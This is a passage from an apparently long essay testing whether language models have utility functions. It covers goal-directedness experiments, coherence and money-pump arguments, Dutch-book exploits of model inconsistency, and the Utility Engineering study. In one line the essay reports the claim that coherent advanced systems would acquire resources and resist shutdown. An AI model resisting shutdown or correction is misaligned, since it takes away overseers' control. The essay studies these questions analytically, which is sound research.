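Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate because these agents' goals come from the user's prompt, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training seems to produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, with no clear hierarchy of goals. The first feature seems the least damaging, because employees also get goals from other people and we can still predict what they do by attributing those goals to them. The second doesn't apply to agents that keep notes between sessions. The third is harder to answer. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability, where a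 small change to a question produces very different behaviour, as potentially the most serious threat to the whole idea.

They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own desires. A utility function could then be useful within a conversation, but what we learned from one conversation would not help us predict the next. Alternatively, a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain all the variation, and the model might not believe everything it says. This explanation is informative only if we specify in advance what would please the user, because otherwise we could describe any answer as an attempt to please.

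### Measurements on language model agents

When an agent fails at a task, it may lack the ability, have false beliefs about its situation, or not be pursuing the goal very hard. Researchers have recently tried to separate these explanations.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, control for ability. They define goal-directedness as

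$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then used simulations to work out how tall its towers would be if it fully used its abilities. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and full use of its abilities would give an average of 17 cm, then its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

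They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only partly. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something fairly general about each model, though all four tasks involved stacking blocks.

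A score below 1 doesn't show that a model has no utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short, and a model that valued both tall towers and short answers would stop measuring early. A score of 1 doesn't show much either, since a thermostat that always acts on its sensor reading would get it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked at beliefs. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, with the whole grid visible in the prompt. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as usually going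 right.

The model was less reliable when the grid contained a distraction. It always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. We could fit this behaviour by giving keys a small positive utility, but the researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. To test whether it was pursuing the exit or following this association, one could state in the prompt that touching the key ends the run and see whether the model still goes for it.

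Arghal and colleagues then trained a small neural network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructed maps were blurry, with about 70 per cent of cells correct, but 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on them. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent on average were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map, though with only four possible moves, some wrong moves would match the reconstructed map by chance. The real grid still explained the moves slightly better overall, with about 87 per cent of them optimal on it.

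The evidence that the model uses these maps is weaker. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's moves only when done at every layer at once, which comes close to showing it a different grid. A map of the grid is also a belief, so even a clear result would not have located a representation of how much the model values reaching the goal.

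### Five tests for an experiment

These standards suggest five tests for an experiment that attributes a utility function to a language model.

1. The researchers fix the outcomes, and the rule for inferring preferences, before they see the choices. "The user's program runs" is a suitable outcome, but "the model writes this exact reply" is not.
2. The fitted function predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, preferably including choices of a different kind.
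3. The preferences stay the same under changes that should not matter, such as the order of the options. The researchers have to say which changes these are and why.
4. The preferences affect other behaviour. A model that ranks one outcome above another in a questionnaire should also, for example, give up more to bring it about.
5. The utility function explains the behaviour better than its rivals do, such as a fixed habit, an instruction in the prompt or the imitation of human answers.

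A thermostat passes the first three tests if the outcome is room temperature. It fails the fourth because its dial controls only the heater, not other ways to keep the room warm, such as closing a window. It fails the fifth because its switching rule predicts its behavior just as well as a utility function does. A chess program that searches ahead can pass all five within chess, where its scores guide its choice of openings, sacrifices and endgames.

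Imitation is an especially strong rival explanation for language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that these models are cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses, which transmit information without creating new content. They defend this view against the objection that models write novel text, arguing that such text may inherit its meaning from human writing, but they think the view faces other difficulties. A model that reproduced what people have written about which outcomes are better could have very consistent preferences in a questionnaire and pass the first three tests. The fourth test would be more revealing, but a model can also imitate how people act on their preferences. To rule out imitation, researchers would need cases where the model's fitted utilities imply different choices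 from those that imitating people would produce.

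## Do coherence arguments show that capable models will acquire utility functions?

Unlike the five tests, which apply to existing models, coherence arguments are about future models. Their proponents reason that an agent whose preferences fit no utility function will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. They expect a capable agent to avoid such losses, and so to end up with preferences that do fit a utility function. If they are right, we should expect future language models to have utility functions even if today's models fail some of the tests.

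### The money pump

The agent that started with tea, spent three pennies on swaps and ended up with tea again was the victim of a money pump. More generally, suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three dollars poorer. A trader who repeats the swaps makes another three dollars.

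The money pump works only if each swap is worth more than a dollar to the agent. A trader can lower the price, or charge the dollar with only a small probability, but *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* points out that arbitrarily small payments may not exist. An agent that gets suspicious and stops trading after two swaps loses only two dollars, so the agent's past trades must also leave its preferences unchanged, as *a confusion about preference orderings* notes.

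An agent that knows which offers are coming can do better. Suppose the trading ends as soon as it refuses an offer. The agent knows that if it held B, it would pay for A. So once it holds C, its choice is between keeping C and ending up with A. It prefers C, so it refuses the next offer, having paid one dollar for something it likes better than A.

*Money-Pump Arguments* replies that other pumps work even on agents with foresight. For example, suppose the agent is offered A for a dollar. If it declines, it is offered B for free, and if it declines again, it chooses between A and C, both free. At the last step it would take C, so at the second step it would take B, which it prefers to C. The first choice is therefore between A for a dollar and B for free. The agent prefers A even at that price, so it pays a dollar for A, although it could have had A for free by declining both offers.

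### From sure losses to expected utility

In the late 2000s the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system must maximise expected utility unless it has weaknesses that make it lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, developed the idea in an Arbital article, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. It argues that many separate theorems support the same conclusion, that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if it isn't defeating its own ends.

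The argument has three steps:

1. An agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. These are worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. We will therefore be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

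Writers who use the argument usually add that such systems would acquire resources and resist being shut down.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem states the first step. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to utility functions and are not about losses. The Dutch book theorem shows that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens, but it constrains only beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

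Shah answered with a small theorem that does start from losses. Suppose an agent has a price for every move between two states of the world, positive if it would pay to move and negative if someone would have to pay it, and that no round trip costs it money. If it would pay to go from state 1 to state 2 and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepts this but objects that the theorem only rules out cycles, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes Completeness, as Shah acknowledges, since it gives the agent a price for every move.

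Money pumps could fill the gap if there were one for each axiom, and Gustafsson (2022) tries to provide them. But these arguments make assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity all assume Completeness, so the dispute depends largely on whether an agent with incomplete preferences must lose anything.

### Can an agent with incomplete preferences avoid losses?

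An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them or may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. We can tell which by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

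The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. No utility function represents these preferences, because B would need the same number as both A and A+, while A+ would need a higher number than A. *Why Not Subagents?*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, calls this pattern strong incompleteness.

Now suppose the agent owns A+. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both offers, it has lost a dollar. But unlike the circular preferences, its preferences did not compel it to accept either one.

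Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent may keep B but will refuse A. Refusing A doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

The rule also never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers. Suppose the agent turned down X earlier, and the rule now forbids Y because the agent likes it less than X, leaving only Z, which the agent likes even less than Y. By transitivity, the agent also likes Z less than X. It would have foreseen that giving up X could lead only to something worse, so it would have kept X and never faced this choice.

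Gustafsson objected that an agent holding B has no reason to refuse A. The agent can no longer get A+, and on Gustafsson's view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. Thornley replied that the coherence argument is a prediction about what AI systems will do, and a system can follow the rule whether or not philosophers consider it rational. Gustafsson also pointed out that an agent could prevent the loss by completing its preferences, but the coherence argument works only if that is the only way to prevent it.

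Avoiding losses is also a low standard. Wentworth once suggested modelling an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee in which each member has a veto, so that it trades only for something it strictly prefers. No trader can exploit such a committee. But if it owns A and must trade it for B before it can get A+, it will refuse B and never get A+. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* separates unexploitability, where an agent's preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, from opportunism, where it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Petersen proves that agents with incomplete preferences can achieve both under certain conditions. They must compare whole plans and, among those still acceptable, choose one that was not worse than any other plan at the outset. In the example, keeping A is a worse plan than trading twice, so the agent won't keep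 A.

*Why Not Subagents?* gives a reason to complete preferences that involves no trader. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of them. On half of all evenings it has mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. On the other half it has anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If it never swaps, it eats mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If it always swaps, it eats anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. The agent prefers the second mix because it has pepperoni in place of mushroom. But an agent that always swaps behaves as though it had a complete ranking, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

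An agent using Petersen's rule would also reject the plan of never swapping. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule just makes the agent's drift towards complete preferences happen at the very start. Thornley similarly grants that an agent using the simpler rule will act as though its preferences were complete once it has turned down a wide enough range of options, though this might take a very long time or never happen. The philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that AI systems need not maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, but thinks we can learn something about how to model them from the way the argument fails.

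Defenders of Completeness can add that an agent with complete preferences is simpler to build, since it needs no special rule. This is a reason to expect complete preferences by default, though a developer might want gaps in a system's preferences, for example to make it easier to shut down. For language models, the more important possibility is an agent that fills these gaps arbitrarily at the start of each task. It would behave as though it had drawn a utility function at random and then maximised it. A utility function could therefore fit its choices within each task, even if no single function fitted its choices across tasks.

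### Incoherence as a pressure

Grace defends the weaker claim that incoherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. An incoherent agent might notice that it is wasting resources and revise its preferences, its makers might revise them, or more coherent agents might outcompete it.

In Grace's example, an assistant signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades her to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes she can't attend. An observer could attribute to the assistant a utility function that ranks this exact sequence first. But if the assistant actually wants a gym, a better gym and more money for its user, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

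Becoming coherent would probably change an agent's goals only slightly. If an agent accepts anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, Grace expects it to settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve, rather than come to prefer some peculiar sequence of trades. It would want roughly what it wanted before but waste less, so it would pursue its goals more effectively. Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It has evidently not made humans coherent, since they still choose inconsistently in Allais's puzzle, and it may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

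Shah largely agreed once Grace distinguished weakly having goals (being drawn to some outcomes some of the time) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah accepts that coherence could move a system from weak to strong goals, but doubts that intelligence alone gives a system even weak ones. In 2021, Shah thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, an early language model, cared about anything.

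Richard Ngo raises the more fundamental objection that nobody has explained which internal features make a real system a maximiser. This matters because Grace's argument depends on a difference between an agent's real preferences and those we can read into its behaviour. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something inside an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replies that this still defines preferences by behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo responds with Ngo's own comparison of utility to health points. He argues that if someone proved that the best way to do triage is to give every patient a number of health points, that would be a real advance, even though the proof would leave "damage" undefined.

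Kokotajlo's reply shows that the concept might be useful, but a prediction that an agent will become more coherent must specify what would change and how to measure it. Language models offer a possible starting point. If a direction in a model's activations tracks and influences its choices, as Gilg and colleagues found for pairs of tasks, researchers could check whether training makes the values measured along that direction more consistent with one another.

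### Can anyone pump a language model?

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that models predicting the next word are bound to be exploitable when we question them in separate conversations. The argument relies on the kind of cycle in the earlier drinks example, where a model's reasoning followed three conflicting rankings. If a model spreads its probability over such rankings and always gives its most likely answer, its preferences can be circular, and a trader can then use it as a money pump.

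Its bets can go wrong in the same way. In one of Goldstein's examples, A and B cannot both be true. The model pays $30 for a bet that wins $100 if A is true and $40 for a bet that wins $100 if B is true. It also sells, for $30, a bet that wins $100 if either is true. Any winnings from the first two bets go to the buyer of the third, so the model loses $40 whatever happens.

The examples are sound, but they do not show that every such model has these flaws. If a model's choice probabilities fit Luce's formula, the option it is more likely to choose from any pair is the one to which the formula assigns the higher number. If such a model always gives its most likely answer, its choices never form a cycle, however uncertain it is. Whether real models produce cycles is an empirical question, and Buchanan and Foster found that the ones they tested rarely did so across separate prompts.

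Other results are mixed. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) examined ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and found that they generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations were in versions trained to chat or follow instructions, so this training does not necessarily make preferences more coherent. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) reports that models used to judge other models' answers often give cyclic rankings. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues, who showed how to build money pumps and Dutch books from models' intransitive preferences and incoherent probabilities.

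In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but far fewer when models reasoned at greater length. This fits the prediction that more capable agents are more coherent. However, in the tests of Continuity and Independence, the researchers told the models to maximise money. Those tests therefore measure how consistently a model can pursue a goal it is given, not whether it has consistent preferences of its own.

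A trader can also exploit inconsistencies other than cycles. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms, and what price change would make the person indifferent between two offers. Suppose a model prices one room at $300 and another at $200 when asked about each alone, but puts the difference at only $40 when asked to compare them. A trader could buy the second room from the model for $200, sell it the first for $300, and then give it the second room and $40 in exchange for the first. The model would have its original room and $60 less. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies between answers to the two kinds of question, even after averaging over repeated answers.

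Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could be sure of winning at odds set by a model's probabilities. They showed 15 models the recent returns of a stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events about the next day, each in a separate session. One model gave a probability of 0.40 that the return would fall in one range, 0.38 for the next range, and 0.82 for either. Betting on the first two and against the third earns about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

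The guaranteed profit averaged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The most accurate models tended to be the most coherent. Yet GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was harder to exploit than Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, which are newer and generally more capable. So greater general capability does not guarantee greater coherence, at least on this task.

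In GPT-OSS-120B, 95 per cent of answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random sampling did not cause most of the incoherence. Irrelevant remarks increased the incoherence. One of the most damaging was a user's note saying that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. However, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt.

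### Who would bear the losses?

That last result fits the earlier suggestion that each conversation produces a separate agent, which Goldstein calls the agent of the context. A model that can see its earlier answers can keep the next one consistent with them, much as Thornley's agent remembers what it has turned down. The agent of the context might therefore be coherent even if the underlying model is not. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI, but this would be much harder if the AI kept a record of its trades.

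When a trader exploits a model across separate conversations, the losses add up only for someone who takes part in all of them. Suppose a shopping assistant serves a million people, and a retailer discovers that it accepts a higher price when the product page mentions an unrelated number. The retailer earns an extra 50 cents from each customer, so the customers lose $500,000 in total. No single conversation contains a cycle, and no running copy of the model can detect a loss. The assistant's developer may eventually notice the complaints and retrain the model.

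For current language models, the pressure is therefore mostly of Grace's second kind, which acts on the makers. Grace describes a person who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball but whose AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may have consistent preferences about red balls on Tuesdays, but together the person and the AI have wasted money. A developer who fixes such problems makes the model consistent with how its users want to spend money. This gives no reason to expect consistent preferences about things that nobody trades.

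A far more capable AI would not necessarily face traders who could exploit it, either. It might meet them in financial markets, but avoiding losses there does not require consistent preferences about everything else. Becoming coherent also has drawbacks, since the agent must spend effort comparing options and give up some of its original preferences.

### Does training penalise inconsistency?

Pretraining scores a model on one text at a time and never compares its answers in two contexts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows that even a perfect predictor can therefore be inconsistent. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts some claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes formally 70 per cent of the time, and the second writes casually 70 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.7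 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. A bettor can buy a one-dollar bet on the claim for 30 cents in casual language and sell the same bet for 70 cents in formal language, making 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data and larger models would not remove this inconsistency, because these probabilities are the best possible predictions of the training text.

In training on human preferences, the usual reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot rank answers in a circle. That does not automatically make the policy consistent too. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no one has yet run standard tests of consistent choice from budgets on the models that newer variants of this training produce.

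Reinforcement learning on outcomes puts some pressure on models to become coherent, at least in their beliefs. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on whether its forecasts came true. Although the training did not target consistency, the profit a bettor could make from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15 per cent overall. It fell by 75 per cent on questions about whether two events would both happen, but consistency between a claim and its negation got worse. Some improvement makes sense, because the facts are consistent with one another and a perfect forecaster would be too. But *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) adjusted forecasts to remove opportunities for guaranteed profit and found no reliable gain in accuracy, so rewarding accuracy may do little to remove the remaining inconsistencies.

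Training does not put even this indirect pressure on preferences when there is no fact for them to match. Suppose developers reward a shopping agent for the money it has left after buying what the user wanted, and some simulated sellers offer it a series of swaps that would leave it with the item it started with and less money. An agent that loses three dollars this way scores lower, so training makes such trades less likely. The agent could learn to rank its options without cycles, but it could also learn to turn down any seller who keeps proposing swaps. And if it prefers charity A to B, B to C, and C to A, it loses no reward unless some task involves choosing between them.

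Developers could penalise incoherence directly. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an adversary that looked for profitable bets. This cut the profit from inconsistent answers about a claim and its negation about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration (stated probabilities that match how often the events happen). A forecaster that gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1 can also be perfectly coherent and often wrong. At seven billion parameters, the model became almost perfectly coherent partly by being almost certain of most of its answers.

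Andrews proposes similar penalties for inconsistent preferences. Developers could calculate them from a model's own choices without deciding which preferences it should have. If the penalties worked, models would come to fit utility functions because their developers chose to train them that way, and the functions could be good or terrible. Andrews also suggests testing consistency within one role at a time, such as a weather forecaster or a grocery shopper, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. A model trained this way could fit one utility function as a grocery shopper and a different one as an investment adviser.

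## How well does one utility function fit a model's choices?

In the best-known test of whether a language model's preferences are consistent, Mazeika and colleagues found that a single utility function predicted about 90% of GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes. The figure would be about 50% for a model that chose at random, so the result supports both the description claim and the prediction claim. But a rough sorting of outcomes into good and bad, which a model could learn from human writing, would predict almost as many choices.

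### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world. Some are trivial ("You receive a kayak"), some are momentous (an asteroid devastates the Earth), and some concern AI (Japan grants citizenship to a selection of AIs). For each question, the researchers showed a model two descriptions, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times with the descriptions in each order. They tested 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary.

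Their random utility model differs from softmax in the shape of the noise. In this version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

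where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a horse has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The square root is then exactly 1, so the model should choose the kayak with probability $\Phi(0.6)$, or 0.73. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the probability would fall to $\Phi(0.3)$, or 0.62. In either case the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so the fitted function can never predict a cycle.

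The researchers fitted the 500 means and 500 standard deviations to 8,965 pairs, about 7 per cent of all possible pairs. After each round of questions, their software mostly picked new pairs whose estimated means were close together and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They tested the fit on other pairs, drawn at random. A prediction counted as correct if the fitted function assigned higher utility to the outcome the model had chosen more often.

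For GPT-4o, 92.0 per cent of the predictions were correct. When the researchers fitted the same kind of function to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random, the figure was 50.3 per cent, so the thousand adjustable numbers do not produce a good fit by themselves. Accuracy also tended to be higher for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.76 between accuracy and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

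GPT-4o was also decisive. On average, 90.3 per cent of its 20 answers about a pair favoured the same outcome. The random program averaged 58.7 per cent, rather than 50, because its answers rarely split exactly ten to ten. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness of larger models as a form of emerging completeness. However, the Completeness axiom allows indifference, so an agent that split its answers evenly on half of all pairs could still satisfy it. And because the test forces a choice, it may not reveal gaps in a decisive model's preferences.

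The paper gives the logarithm of the probability that three outcomes form a cycle as −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the random program. The accompanying chart uses base-10 logarithms, so the probabilities are about 2.5 per cent and 33 per cent. The text puts the probability below 1 per cent for the largest models, which may be true of some other model but is not true of GPT-4o. Three fair coin tosses would produce a cycle only 25 per cent of the time, less often than the random program did, so the measure is apparently not a simple count of strict cycles. Even so, cycles were more than ten times as common for the random program as for GPT-4o.

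### What a rough ranking would achieve

A utility function can predict a model's choices much better than chance even if the model's preferences are coarse. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into five equally sized grades, from terrible to excellent. It always prefers the better grade, but its choices within a grade follow no pattern. Two outcomes drawn at random have different grades about 80 per cent of the time, and a utility function that captured only the grades would predict all of those choices. It would also predict about half of the remaining 20 per cent by luck, so its accuracy would be about 90 per cent, close to the 92 per cent for GPT-4o.

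Such a model would still have a crude utility function, but not one that could support fine comparisons. This matters for the paper's most widely quoted results, the exchange rates between lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives, then calculated how many lives in one country were worth as much as one in another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two curves have the same slope $a$ and differ in height by $d$, the exchange rate is $e^{d/a}$. With a slope of 0.5, a height difference of 0.35 gives an exchange rate of about two, and a difference of 1.15 gives about ten. Modest errors in the fitted utilities can therefore cause large errors in the exchange rate.

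A model that only imitated human writing would also rank outcomes consistently, even if it had no preferences of its own. People have written a great deal about asteroids, poverty and money, and they broadly agree about which outcomes are good.

Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. As models became more capable, their utilities became more alike, even across model families, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. They also had Llama-3.3-70B play more than 30 political figures and groups, and fitted a utility function to each one's preferences among US policies. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump. Evidently, one model can produce several different sets of orderly preferences by imitation.

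The researchers reply that utilities have far more structure than a simple bias and make it possible to maximise something, so their origin in training data does not make them harmless. That is fair, since people also learn much of what they value from others. But we can't learn from pairwise questions about hypothetical outcomes whether a system that has learned what people value is disposed to bring it about. It would be better to compare GPT-4o's utility function with one fitted to people or to other models than with random answers. If that other function predicted GPT-4o's choices nearly as well as GPT-4o's own, there would be little evidence of values particular to GPT-4o.

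The good fit has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* applied the same Thurstonian method to 28 combinations of model and subject, and found a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944. The mean was 0.986 for religions, 0.937 for animals, 0.934 for countries and 0.921 for policies. In the first three subjects, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so a preference for saving more lives would predict many of the choices. The policies had no such number, which may be why they fitted least well. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 0.936, about as high as the rest. Andrews considers the strength of the original finding contested, because stress tests that varied the details of the outcomes showed substantial incoherence.

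### Are order effects a way of expressing indifference?

Asked to choose between a car and $1,000, GPT-4o chose the car regardless of which option was listed first. It chose the money just as consistently when the sum was $10,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to express indifference by always answering "A" when it has to pick a letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B" when it had no clear preference.

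Their method averages over the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split. Without this averaging, the utility functions predicted held-out choices noticeably less well across a wide range of models. The researchers regard the improvement as strong evidence for their interpretation.

The improvement would also occur if the models were merely biased towards one letter, because averaging over the two orders removes such a bias. Suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 2 plus the value of option A minus the value of option B. If the options are equally good, the model answers "A" 88 per cent of the time in both orders. If one is better by 5, the model picks it more than 99 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 95 per cent of the time when it is listed second. The bias decides close comparisons and hardly affects the others, which is the pattern the researchers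 observed, but the model isn't using it to express anything.

Whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap makes little difference for fitting utilities, since either way the two options have similar values. It matters more for Completeness. An indifferent agent should start to prefer the money as soon as the sum rises slightly above $3,000, whereas an agent with a preferential gap might still answer "A" at $3,500 and $4,000. The published example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, which is too large a step to distinguish the two. Raising the sum gradually could distinguish them, as could letting the model answer that the options are equal.

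### Lotteries, probes and open questions

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities behave as expected utility theory requires. They added lotteries, such as an equal chance of $100 or nothing, to the list of outcomes and fitted a utility to each. Suppose $100 has a utility of 0.8 and nothing has −0.4. The lottery's expected utility is 0.2, so if its fitted utility is 0.5, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between the error and MMLU scores.

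The growing agreement between the Thurstonian numbers and how models treat risk tells us more about the models than the pairwise fit does, because the numbers measure how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, and the two need not match. But the trend does not show that expected utility theory describes the models better than other rules would, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst prize.

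The trend was weaker, with a correlation of −0.68, when the question did not state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of each possible candidate winning, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A model can't pass this version by doing arithmetic on numbers in the prompt.

In a related test, the researchers checked whether models value means according to the ends they lead to. In one of 20 scenarios, Bob can work hard for a promotion, which gives him a 70 per cent chance of getting it and a 30 per cent chance of burning out. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 per cent. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.4 and not working hard −0.6. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard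 work making promotion less likely, so the models' values don't fit just any set of probabilities. The models may still have learned from text that hard work is admirable, without valuing it for its results.

To look for utilities inside the models, *Utility Engineering* used linear probes, which predict a quantity by taking a weighted sum of a model's activations. Each probe took the activations for a single outcome and predicted the mean and standard deviation of its utility. These utilities predicted Llama-3.2-1B's choices at near chance, but they predicted Llama-3.3-70B's almost as well as utilities fitted directly to its choices. The model read one outcome at a time, so this suggests that large models represent roughly how good an outcome is without comparing it to an alternative.

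A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. A model that understands human writing must represent how people feel about events, for example to continue a story about them, and a probe could read utilities from that representation. Gilg and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence for the internal-cause claim because it changed the model's choices.

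The last of these tests used open questions, such as which painting in a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility on more than 60 per cent of questions, and models with higher MMLU scores tended to do so more often. This is some evidence that the utilities predict choices in another format. However, the models still often chose a different option, and the questions only asked for an opinion. A painting's fame could also explain both its fitted utility and the model's answer.

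### Retraining a model's utilities

Developers might want to replace a model's undesirable utilities. Mazeika and colleagues tried to give Llama-3.1-8B the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a body of randomly selected people who deliberate on a public question. They simulated the citizens by drawing profiles from US census data, assigning each a political party at random, and having Llama-3.3-70B vote in character, with six citizens per question. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,196 questions to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens did.

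The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. The share of open questions on which it chose its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, so the link between its utilities and its open answers mostly remained. The researchers also report less political bias after training.

A short round of training changed the answers substantially, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct them but also suggests that this model's stated preferences were not deeply rooted. The test questions used the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so they are better evidence that the training generalized to new pairs than that it generalized to new outcomes. Before training, the smaller model already agreed with the simulated citizens on 73.2 per cent of questions, which is evidence of a shared ranking.

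### Choices from budgets

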